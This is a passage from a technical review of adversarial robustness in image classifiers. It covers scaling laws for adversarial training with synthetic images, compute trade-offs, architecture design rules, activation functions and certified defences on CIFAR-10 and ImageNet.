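The Greek letters here are unrelated to their earlier uses. The fitted exponents are $\alpha$ = 0.24 for size and $\beta$ = 0.23 for data, with multipliers $A$ = 6.69 and $B$ = 9.89. The remaining loss $E$ is 0.48, and the two quality adjustments are $\zeta$ = −0.28 and $\epsilon$ = 0.16. Because $\epsilon$ is positive, worse images raise the loss that no amount of data can remove. Because $\zeta$ is negative, adding more of them also helps less.

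Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first five constants to 40 runs with DG images, then held them fixed and fitted $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ to runs with three of the EDM datasets. The formula accurately predicted the losses for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, which they had left out of the fitting. It failed for the worst images (FID 35.54), which needed a more complicated formula that allows for earlier overfitting on poor data.

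The fitted line accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496$L$ converts the loss $L$ into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. For a WideResNet-70-16 trained on 100 million EDM images, the three terms of the loss are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.57. More than three quarters of the loss comes from the last term, which neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce.

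The table below applies the formula to five networks that were not used to fit it. The predictions use the published constants, which are rounded, and subtract one point to allow for AutoAttack. The first three networks are from Wang and colleagues, and the last two from Bartoldson and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 63.0% | 63.69% |
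| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 120 million | 66.9% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 69.5% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 70.0% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 72.5% | 73.71% |

The formula's predictions for these five networks are all too low, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. One likely reason is that the networks also trained on real photographs. A new network that beats its predicted score by one point is unremarkable, because ordinary WideResNets do the same. The formula predicts differences more accurately. For WideResNet-28-10, it predicts that training for six times as long adds 3.9 points, and the measured gain is 3.62.

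### Dividing a computing budget

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. Training these networks takes about $7822ND$ FLOPs, compared with a usual estimate of $6ND$ for language models. The figure is higher partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and partly because an adversarial training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, while an ordinary step takes about three.

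With a budget of $C$ FLOPs, a larger network can see fewer images. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives the best size $N^*$ and the best number of images $D^*$:

$$N^* \propto C^{a},\quad D^* \propto C^{b},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta},\quad b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The fit gives $a$ = 0.48 and $b$ = 0.52, so if the computing budget grows tenfold, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and trained with about 3.3 times as many images.

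This formula uses the same exponents for every FID. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a method that lets them vary, which finds the run with the lowest loss at each computing budget. With the worst images, the exponent was 0.73 for network size ($a$) and 0.27 for the number of images ($b$), so ten times the budget calls for a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many images. With PFGM++ images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, so the same increase calls for a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. When images are poor, adding more soon stops being worthwhile, and extra compute is better used on a larger network. The right network size therefore depends on the generator, and a test that fixes the size of every network can favour the network whose size suits the images.

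The WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, the best plain WideResNet before the work of Bartoldson and colleagues, was too large for its compute budget. It has 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images during training, using about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. With the same budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters and can therefore process about 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and needs about 70% less computation to classify an image.

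This comparison matches training compute but not data. The smaller network used 300 million synthetic images from three generators, and the larger one used 50 million from EDM alone. The formula predicts a gain of about half a point, mostly from the better division of the budget and partly from the slightly lower FID, but the actual gain was 0.90 points. If a team had also changed the activation function, it could easily have attributed the entire gain to that change.

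Bartoldson and colleagues also matched the older network's accuracy with 20% less training compute. For instance, a network with 122 million parameters that processes 175 million images in training takes 20% less compute than one with 267 million parameters that processes 100 million. The exact size doesn't matter much, since they estimate that halving a network from its best size and training it longer to reach the same loss takes only about 10% more compute.

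The study's best network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71%. Its training data contained 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, and one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven synthetic images. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly seven times the compute used for the WideResNet-70-16. It beat that network by 3.02 points. The smaller WideResNet-82-8 gained 0.90 points over the WideResNet-70-16 with no extra training compute, and the other 2.12 points came with the nearly sevenfold increase in compute.

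These figures exclude the processor time needed to generate the images. At the speed Wang and colleagues report for EDM, generating 300 million images would take about four weeks on four A100 processors, roughly as much processor time as they needed to train their WideResNet-70-16.

### The plateau near 90%

As $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, only the last term of the formula remains. With perfect images ($F=0$), the loss approaches 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that no amount of scaling will solve the benchmark. Even with perfect images, getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, which is about 700 million times the training compute of their best network.

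The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, since no generator in the study has an FID below 1.65. With PFGM++ images, the same formula levels off at about 84%. The more complicated formula gives a limit of about 87% for perfect images. An FID of zero is an odd definition of perfect, because copies of the training photographs would achieve it. The existence of a plateau is partly assumed, because the formula includes a constant term $E$ from the start.

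To find out whether the plateau was real, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the unaltered versions.

The human participants were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. If they had correctly classified all 7,371 images the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

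Some of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four participants gave the right label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The 727 images that met neither condition were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong label because the attack had made the object look like something else, such as a cat that now looked like a bird. The rest showed no clear object.

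The agreement between the human score and the predicted plateau is probably partly luck. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, so they alone would put the limit at about 93%. Some of the other human errors were ordinary mistakes, since people also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. Networks could also exceed 90.46%, because RobustBench scores them against the original label and they could detect traces of the original object that people cannot see. However, the attack was aimed at the network, and one designed to fool people might well have lowered the human score further.

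The study still gives good reason to think that perfect robust accuracy is impossible at this attack limit. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Ranking defences this way would require a different method of choosing which images to remove. They removed only images that their own network had misclassified, so the shortened test set would favour that network over its rivals.

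### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that compute buys robustness slowly. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the network's size, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the training schedule and whether the training set included one million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack result at each of 19 levels of compute and fitted

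$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}.$$

In the scaling law of Debenedetti and colleagues, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which is about 1.4 points for a network at 60%. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts about three points for the same increase, starting from the compute budget of the WideResNet-70-16. Part of the difference may come from rounding, since an exponent published as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Debenedetti and colleagues also never used more than one million synthetic images, so their larger compute budgets could not add new data beyond that limit. They did find that accuracy rose faster with compute when the training set included synthetic images. Both studies find that accuracy rises slowly with compute, but they share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent.

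Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference without synthetic images and a smaller one with them, while network size mattered more. Their most troubling finding was that they could not reproduce a result from Gowal and colleagues. With the same network, number of synthetic images and training schedule, they got 59.92% instead of 63.58%, even after checking the published code. This gap of 3.66 points is larger than the gain either formula predicts from ten times the compute. A team that compares its network with someone else's curve should therefore first check that its code can reproduce a point on that curve.

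The relative benefits of more data and larger models can be quite different on other tasks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing ImageNet classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. For a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues instead predicts a larger gain from data, with 3.3 points of accuracy from ten times the images and 2.0 points from ten times the parameters.

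The two results do not really conflict. Zimmerli and colleagues used attacks of unlimited size, such as geometric masks and style changes, and most of the classifiers they tested had not been adversarially trained. The classifiers also differed in architecture and training method, and those trained on more data tended to be larger. Both studies found that gains diminish with scale and that better data can compensate for having less of it. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected collection, was the most robust model in the survey, slightly ahead of models trained on about 155 times as many images.

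Adversarial training on ImageNet has gained much more from scale than the CIFAR-10 results might suggest. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. To save compute, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short phase on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a smaller test, halving the width and height of the pre-training images cut compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Because this kind of recipe needs less compute to reach similar robustness, a scaling law fitted to the standard recipe would underestimate what an ordinary network can achieve with the same budget.

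For certified defences, *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that enlarging a network without adding data made it more accurate on unaltered images, but a smaller share of its answers came with a proof of robustness. Adding synthetic images solved the problem.

### Networks and recipes outside the fit

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula only to WideResNets. They excluded runs of networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million images with an FID below 10, which did worse than the formula predicted. Including these runs changes the constants only slightly. But the efficient WideResNet-82-8 belongs to the excluded group, so the advice to train smaller networks on more images is based partly on runs outside the main fit.

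A WideResNet curve is still useful for judging other architectures. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. Their ViT-B/2 trained for 2,000 epochs with the same 50 million synthetic images as the WideResNet-70-16. It reached 71.31%, which is 0.62 points higher than the WideResNet, with 56% as much computation per image. The scaling formula predicts that a smaller WideResNet that needs the same computation as the transformer would score 0.7 points lower than the WideResNet-70-16. At equal compute, the transformer's lead is therefore about 1.3 points.

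A little of this lead comes from tuning, since the transformer scored 71.07% with the loss settings that suit WideResNets. The two networks also used different optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, but this explains very little of the lead. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 to the transformer's optimiser raised its score only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The transformer reached only 75.06% accuracy on unaltered images when trained with the WideResNet's optimiser.

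A larger transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, higher than any score in the April 2026 RobustBench table. Judging by its training speed, it used roughly nine times the compute of the WideResNet-70-16, compared with seven times for the WideResNet-94-16. It was also trained on each of its 50 million synthetic images about eight times. The same transformer scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, so repeating images still helped a great deal. The scaling formula does not cover this case because it comes from runs that used nearly every image once.

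The benefit of a better training method can also depend on how much synthetic data is used. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained classifiers to produce internal features similar to those of the diffusion model that made the images. Without synthetic images, this raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 by 2.44 points. For a WideResNet-28-10, the gain was 0.74 points with one million synthetic images and 0.55 with 20 million. The first figure comes from a different network, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the benefits of the method and the synthetic images partly overlap.

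Their results also show how to express a method's benefit in terms of compute. With one million synthetic images, the new method reached 64.09% after 400 epochs, and the standard method reached 63.96% after 800. The new method adds only about 4% to the training time per epoch, so at this point on the curve it gives about the same gain as doubling the number of epochs.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic images help. They found that a network trained with synthetic images can classify using fewer independent directions in its features, possibly because these images are easier to classify than photographs. If they are right, the FID terms in the scaling formula may stand in for some other property of the images. That would matter little for EDM with different numbers of steps, where images with lower FID are mostly more useful, but it could matter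 a great deal for a new type of generator. For example, with large datasets the formula would rank StyleGAN2 above the diffusion model of 2021, although StyleGAN2's images were less useful.

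## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data

A scaling law can only estimate what a standard network would have scored. Training the old and new networks on the same images measures the architecture's contribution directly. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the comparison of this kind that is closest to the top of the leaderboard. They looked for design rules that would make any convolutional network more robust, tested each rule on ImageNet, and then applied them all to the WideResNets that most researchers use on CIFAR-10.

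### Design rules and how Peng and colleagues tested them

The experiments started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with about 26 million parameters, and changed one component at a time while keeping the number of parameters almost constant. To save compute, they used a one-step attack for training and ten steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, for testing.

The first rule concerns depth and width. A residual network consists of several stages, and each stage works at a lower image resolution than the one before, usually with more channels. For a network of $n$ stages, where stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks and $W_i$ channels, the width-depth ratio is

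$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

The sum leaves out the last stage because earlier work had found that shrinking that stage improves robustness. Peng and colleagues trained randomly chosen networks with three to six stages and selected the most robust 10% at each attack limit. The width-to-depth ratios common to all these groups were between 7.5 and 13.5, while ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. A robust network should therefore be deeper and narrower than usual.

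The second rule concerns the stem, the first few layers of the network, which shrink the image before the main stages. In some recent networks, the stem cuts the image into separate square patches. Overlapping patches worked better, and ordinary convolutions that left part of the shrinking to the first stage worked about as well as the best patches.

The third rule adds squeeze-and-excitation to the residual block. This operation averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to scale each channel up or down. The rule also replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape.

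Applied one after another, the rules gave these results on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.59% |
| + new depths and widths | 33.87% |
| + new stem | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 39.65% |

Peng and colleagues trained each version three times, and the standard deviations are between 0.10 and 0.31 points, so every step is a real improvement. None of these networks was trained on synthetic images.

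### The pair with 50 million synthetic images

On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues trained RaWideResNet-70-16, a redesigned WideResNet-70-16, on the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had used to train the original. The redesigned network reaches 71.07% robust accuracy and the original 70.69%, a difference of 38 test images.

Both networks have 267 million parameters, and Wu and colleagues list the same batch size (1,024) and number of epochs (2,000) for both. But the redesigned network needs about 1.5 times as much computation per image, based on a count of the multiplications in the residual blocks. It has 71 of these blocks, only ten of them in the last stage, while the plain network has 33 slightly wider ones, 11 in each stage.

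The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that enlarging a plain WideResNet-70-16 until it needs 1.5 times the computation would add about 0.5 points, slightly more than the redesign achieved. The formula is not accurate enough to rule out a benefit from the design rules here, but there is no sign of one at equal compute.

Chance is less of a concern for this pair, whose results differ by 0.38 points. Judging by the repeated runs of WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images, a gap between two single runs must be at least 0.33 points to be significant. But the larger network may vary more from run to run.

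Changing the training data for the same network has a far larger effect. The plain WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues scores 13.5 points higher than the one Rebuffi and colleagues trained without added images, a difference about 35 times the gain from the redesign. However, Wang and colleagues also trained their network for five times as many epochs.

The architecture's measured gain also depends on the attack. The redesigned network leads by 1.39 points under 20-step PGD but by 0.38 under AutoAttack, so testing the pair with PGD alone would make the gain look more than three times as large.

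### A weaker baseline

Peng and colleagues report larger gains with one million synthetic images, and describe their rules as adding one to three points even to the best training methods. The size of these gains depends on whose baseline one uses. Wang and colleagues had already trained the same plain networks with the same number of images, batch size and epochs, and their scores were higher:

| One million synthetic images | Plain (Peng and colleagues) | Plain (Wang and colleagues) | Redesigned |
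|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 61.66% | 63.35% | 65.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 65.02% | 65.54% | 66.33% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 34.26% | 35.65% | 37.24% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 37.77% | 38.69% | 38.73% |

Against the stronger baseline, the gain on CIFAR-10 falls from 3.45 points to 1.76 for the smaller network and from 1.31 to 0.79 for the larger one. On CIFAR-100, the larger network gains only 0.04 points.

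The activation function probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used SiLU in all their WideResNets, whereas Peng and colleagues describe ReLU as the default in unmodified blocks. If Peng and colleagues' plain WideResNets used ReLU, the reported gains include the benefit of an activation function that the leading WideResNets already used. The comparison with 50 million images avoids this problem because its baseline is Wang and colleagues' own model.

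Training both networks on the same images is not enough for a fair comparison when one team trains both, because that team usually has more reason to tune the new network than the old one. Checking the old network's score against one from another team takes no extra work when the settings match.

### Moving capacity out of the last stage

Two earlier studies reached similar conclusions about depth and width. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of the three stages of a WideResNet-34-10, which normally have five blocks each. They adversarially trained 125 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage.

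More parameters did not reliably improve robustness. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million, and networks with about 20 million differed by up to six points under PGD. The standard design ranked 45th of the 125 networks. All of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and half the parameters of the standard design. Picking the best of 125 networks by test score exaggerates its lead somewhat, but the pattern among the top five is harder to attribute to luck.

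Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. Huang, Wang and colleagues therefore kept five blocks per stage, cut the width of the last stage to 40% of the usual value, and then doubled all three widths. The result, WideResNet-34-R, has 68 million parameters. They compared it with a WideResNet-34-12, which has 66 million, and tested both with and without outside data:

| Training | WideResNet-34-12 | WideResNet-34-R |
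|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| With 500,000 outside photographs | 60.96% | 61.56% |

This is one of the few experiments that cross architecture with data. In the notation used for leaderboard rows, with TRADES as the starting point, the architecture effect $A$ is 1.63 points, the data effect $D$ is 9.13 and the interaction $I$ is −1.03. The new network scores higher with or without the outside photographs, but adding them reduces its lead by more than half. Since these appear to be single runs, the interaction could be partly due to chance.

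The table shows the best checkpoint of each run. At the end of training, WideResNet-34-R leads by 2.42 points with TRADES and by 0.59 with outside data. The measured benefit of the architecture therefore depends on when training stops, but hardly so when images are added, because robust overfitting then almost disappears.

RobustBench lists WideResNet-34-R twice, both times trained with outside data. Its robust accuracy is 61.56% without weight averaging and 62.54% with it. Weight averaging improved robust accuracy more than the redesign did, and it requires no change to the network.

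Networks with equal parameter counts can also differ in how much computation they need. Each stage of a WideResNet has twice as many channels as the one before, but half the image height and width. A block in the last stage therefore has 16 times as many parameters as one in the first, but needs about the same computation. Moving parameters from the last stage to the earlier ones thus increases the network's total computation. WideResNet-34-R needs twice as much computation per image as WideResNet-34-12, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

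Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their results by the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. A small $L$ means that small changes to an image can only change the output a little. They prove that for a network with random Gaussian weights, the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

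where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. The bound rises with width, and with depth it can grow exponentially. A larger network can fit the attacked training images better but may also react more strongly to small changes.

This bound applies to random weights, and trained networks follow it only loosely. When Huang, Wang and colleagues narrowed the first stage of a trained network, that stage's measured sensitivity fell but the whole network's did not. Narrowing the last stage did reduce the whole network's sensitivity. The theory helps explain why size can reduce robustness, but the advice about the last stage is based on the experiments.

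### A comparison at equal compute

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by matching networks on computation instead of parameters. They trained more than 1,200 networks and also concluded that deep, narrow networks with a small last stage are the most robust. For a given amount of computation, they recommend a 7 to 3 ratio between the total number of blocks and the sum of the width factors.

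They also designed a new block. It applies the activation function before each convolution, splits the convolutions into parallel and chained groups, and adds a modified squeeze-and-excitation block. On a network the size of WideResNet-70-16, the new block raised accuracy under PGD from 56.78% to 60.48%. Combining the block and the scaling rule gives a family of networks called RobustResNets. With TRADES, 100 epochs and no added images, their robust accuracies, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

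| Network | Parameters | Billion operations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 | 54.42% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 | 56.29% |

These results are strong evidence that architecture matters. The gains of 2.76 and 3.49 points come with about half the parameters and nearly the same compute. They are also many times the standard deviations across runs, which are at most 0.3. The smallest RobustResNet even beats the largest WideResNet with less than a seventh of the compute.

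The advantage shrinks with better training. Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison using CutMix, weight averaging and 400 epochs, still without added images. RobustResNet-A1 reached 59.39%, 1.89 points more than the WideResNet-28-10 of Rebuffi and colleagues. RobustResNet-A4 reached 61.10% and led WideResNet-70-16 by 1.03 points, less than a third of its earlier lead. The earlier, weaker training recipe had evidently hurt WideResNet-70-16 more than RobustResNet-A4.

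RobustResNet-A1 scored 63.70% with 500,000 outside photographs. Huang, Lu and colleagues compare this with 62.80% for a WideResNet-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020. Rebuffi and colleagues later got 63.05% from the same architecture with the same kind of outside data, which reduces RobustResNet-A1's lead to 0.65 points.

The study's entry on RobustBench ranks 14th, with a robust accuracy of 65.79%. The fair comparison is with other models that used outside photographs, and two of these, both plain WideResNet-70-16s, score higher, at 65.87% and 66.56%. All three networks need about 39 billion operations per image. However, RobustBench lists the entry as WideResNet-A4, which suggests that it uses the new depths and widths but the ordinary block. The better of the two competitors also trained for 800 epochs, twice as long as the study's recipe. The three results therefore do not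 show whether the full redesign helps with outside data.

The two groups agree about depth and width but disagree about squeeze-and-excitation. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary version lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and that the block needs an extra connection around it. Peng and colleagues suspected that the cause was the reduction ratio, which determines how much the block compresses the channel averages. Huang, Lu and colleagues had used a ratio of 16. Peng and colleagues tried six ratios on a WideResNet-22-10 and found gains at low ratios and losses at 32 and above. However, their network still gained 0.51 points at 16, so the ratio alone does not explain the disagreement. The network Huang, Lu and colleagues used was about ten times as large, which may also matter.

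### Activation functions

No two of the earlier leaderboard rows for the activation function PSSiLU listed models trained on the same number of synthetic images, so readers could not tell from them whether PSSiLU helped. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) compared models with and without PSSiLU that were trained on the same number of synthetic images.

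They first varied the shape of activation functions in networks without adversarial training and attacked them with a deliberately weak attack, so that differences would be visible. Two properties helped. The function should give positive outputs for negative inputs, and it should bend sharply near zero without having an actual corner. They combined the two in

$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x) = x\,\frac{\sigma(\alpha x)-\beta}{1-\beta},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

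The network learns $\alpha$, which controls the bend, and $\beta$, which controls the output for negative inputs. All layers share them, so the network has only two extra parameters. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the function is SiLU.

Dai and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially with six million synthetic images and different activation functions:

| Activation function | Robust accuracy |
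|---|---|
| Softplus | 49.14% |
| SiLU | 55.10% |
| ReLU | 59.27% |
| Softplus with one learned parameter | 60.94% |
| SiLU with one learned parameter | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 61.96% |

PSSiLU beats ReLU by 2.69 points here and by 4.54 points in a ResNet-18. Both differences are well beyond chance variation. Adding PSSiLU's two extra parameters gave a larger gain than Peng and colleagues' redesign did with 50 million images.

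The SiLU result is suspiciously low. Rebuffi and colleagues got 60.73% from a WideResNet-28-10 with SiLU and only one million images from the same type of generator, though they also used TRADES, weight averaging and a long schedule. Huang, Lu and colleagues found a possible reason for the low result, which is that smooth activation functions depend heavily on weight decay, a technique that keeps shrinking the weights during training. These functions work well only when the normalisation layers' parameters are exempt from it.

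The ranking of activation functions changes with the training recipe. With the 100-epoch recipe, Huang, Lu and colleagues found ReLU as good as or better than smooth functions in most cases. With 400 epochs and weight averaging, SiLU became better than ReLU. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues got 30.59% with ReLU, 32.22% with PSSiLU and 34.07% with SiLU, whereas Dai and colleagues had found SiLU clearly worse than the other two. These experiments differ in dataset, network and training method, so the data alone may not explain the change. Whatever the cause, PSSiLU's lead over ReLU in one experiment can't simply be added to another model's score. The leading WideResNets already use SiLU with a recipe that suits it, and nobody has shown that PSSiLU would improve them.

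### Do rankings survive a change of data?

A table of models trained without synthetic images would be a good guide to architecture if the order of the networks stayed the same once everyone added them. Testing this requires at least two networks, each trained with and without the extra images. The table below collects the gains from the redesigned networks for which such results exist:

| New network and its standard counterpart | Gain without added images | Gain with added images |
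|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-R, WideResNet-34-12 | 1.63 | 0.60 (outside photographs) |
| RobustResNet-A1, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.89 | 0.65 (outside photographs) |
| RaWideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.51 | 1.76 (1 million synthetic) |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, WideResNet-70-16 | 1.94 | 0.79 (1 million synthetic), 0.38 (50 million) |

The redesigned network outperforms the baseline in every comparison, but its lead is always smaller with added images. A single team produced all the results in the first comparison, while each of the others takes at least one baseline from another group. In the last two rows, the baselines with synthetic images come from Wang and colleagues.

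The third row also depends on the choice of loss. The 3.51-point gain comes from plain adversarial training. When Peng and colleagues trained the same two networks with TRADES and no added images, the redesign gained only 0.31 points. The recipe with synthetic images also uses TRADES, so 0.31 is arguably the better baseline, and relative to it, synthetic images increased the gain. The interaction for this pair could therefore be positive or negative.

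Selection also affects these comparisons, because researchers publish a new architecture when it beats the old one, usually on the ordinary training set. Any part of that lead due to luck would not carry over to the next experiment, so the lead would tend to shrink even if the data made no difference. Architectures that perform worse with 50,000 training images but would perform better with 50 million are unlikely to be published.

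Vision transformers may be such a case. Wu and colleagues trained their ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different proportions of synthetic images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 56.85% with no synthetic images, 66.73% with a fifth and 73.77% with nine tenths. The networks in the studies above mostly score three to five points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. If the same gap applies, the transformer trained without synthetic images would score about 53% under AutoAttack, below the 57.14% of the WideResNet-70-16 from 2020. With 50 million synthetic images, the transformer is ahead by 0.62 points.

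The comparison behind this apparent reversal is not quite fair. Wu and colleagues tested the transformer at the end of training, whereas the WideResNet had early stopping, which can add several points when there are no synthetic images. With early stopping, the transformer might have matched it. The transformer's lead with synthetic images is also not uniform, since on CIFAR-100 it effectively ties with the WideResNet-70-16, at 42.74% to 42.67%.

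In this experiment, the transformer did best with 90% synthetic images, while Wang and colleagues found 80% best for WideResNets. Comparing the two networks on "the same data" could therefore mean giving both the same mixture, which will suit one of them better, or giving each its own best mixture from the same pool of images. The second approach is more useful for choosing a network, but it requires searching for the best mixture for each candidate.

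### Architecture-search benchmarks

A large benchmark with a fixed list of networks could settle the question, unlike comparisons of a few hand-picked networks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) introduced the first such benchmark for adversarial training, NAS-RobBench-201. Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a program to choose a network's structure. Testing each candidate takes a lot of computation, so researchers train every network in a fixed collection once and publish the results for others to look up.

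NAS-RobBench-201 contains 6,466 different architectures, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 16 by 16 pixel images and 120 classes. Building it took 107,000 GPU hours, or about 5.5 per architecture on each dataset. It removes the usual selection problem because it includes the networks that performed worse as well as the best ones.

The benchmark allows a comparison of rankings across three sets of real images, but it doesn't include the same networks trained with added synthetic images. Synthetic images need not make an epoch longer, so retraining all 6,466 networks on CIFAR-10 with them would take roughly another 36,000 GPU hours on the same schedule. A random sample of 100 networks would take about 550 GPU hours and would show whether the order changes much. The experiment would also have to include longer schedules, because much of the benefit of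 synthetic images appears only with longer training.

Architecture search has not yet produced networks that clearly beat careful manual design. In the 100-epoch comparison by Huang, Lu and colleagues, three networks found by search scored 47.48%, 51.37% and 52.90%, against 51.66% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 54.42% for RobustResNet-A1, all with about the same computation. In the earlier *RobArch* (2023), Peng and colleagues complain that architecture research rarely limits network size, which makes it unclear where the robustness comes from. They tested components under fixed parameter budgets and derived 18 guidelines.

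Crossed experiments therefore remain few, and most cover only two networks. They show that the gain from a redesign can be several times as large with 50,000 photographs as with 50 million synthetic images, but there are too few to show how often two architectures swap ranks when the data changes. If a new network has no result with synthetic images, nobody can tell from its score on the original training set where it would rank among the leaders.

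### Certified defences

Certified defences offer a second test of the same question. They are usually scored by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation within a set size would change the prediction. A new component cannot raise this score merely by making adversarial examples harder to find, which is how several of the add-on defences gained their high AutoAttack scores.

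One common method uses the Lipschitz constant. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$ under the ℓ2 distance, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the difference between two class scores by at most $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. The predicted class cannot change if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than that. For a network with $L=1$ and $\varepsilon$ = 36/255, a usual limit for these defences, the highest score must lead by about 0.20.

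An ordinary network has no useful guarantee of this kind. The simplest bound on $L$ multiplies the constants of all the layers, so 30 layers that can each double a change in their input give a bound of about a billion, and the network would need a lead of some 200 million. The architecture therefore determines whether a proof is possible. Designers use layers whose constants they can calculate and keep small, such as orthogonal layers, which leave the length of every input unchanged.

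*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) builds on a network called LiResNet, whose main part is 12 linear residual blocks with 512 channels each. The new version makes the dense layers near the end orthogonal and adds eight more orthogonal layers with 2,048 neurons each. Each orthogonal weight matrix is computed from an unconstrained square matrix $V$. A Cholesky decomposition gives the triangular matrix $T$ with $VV^\top = TT^\top$, and the layer uses $T^{-1}V$, which is always orthogonal. Training can then adjust $V$ freely, and the network gains capacity without a larger Lipschitz constant.

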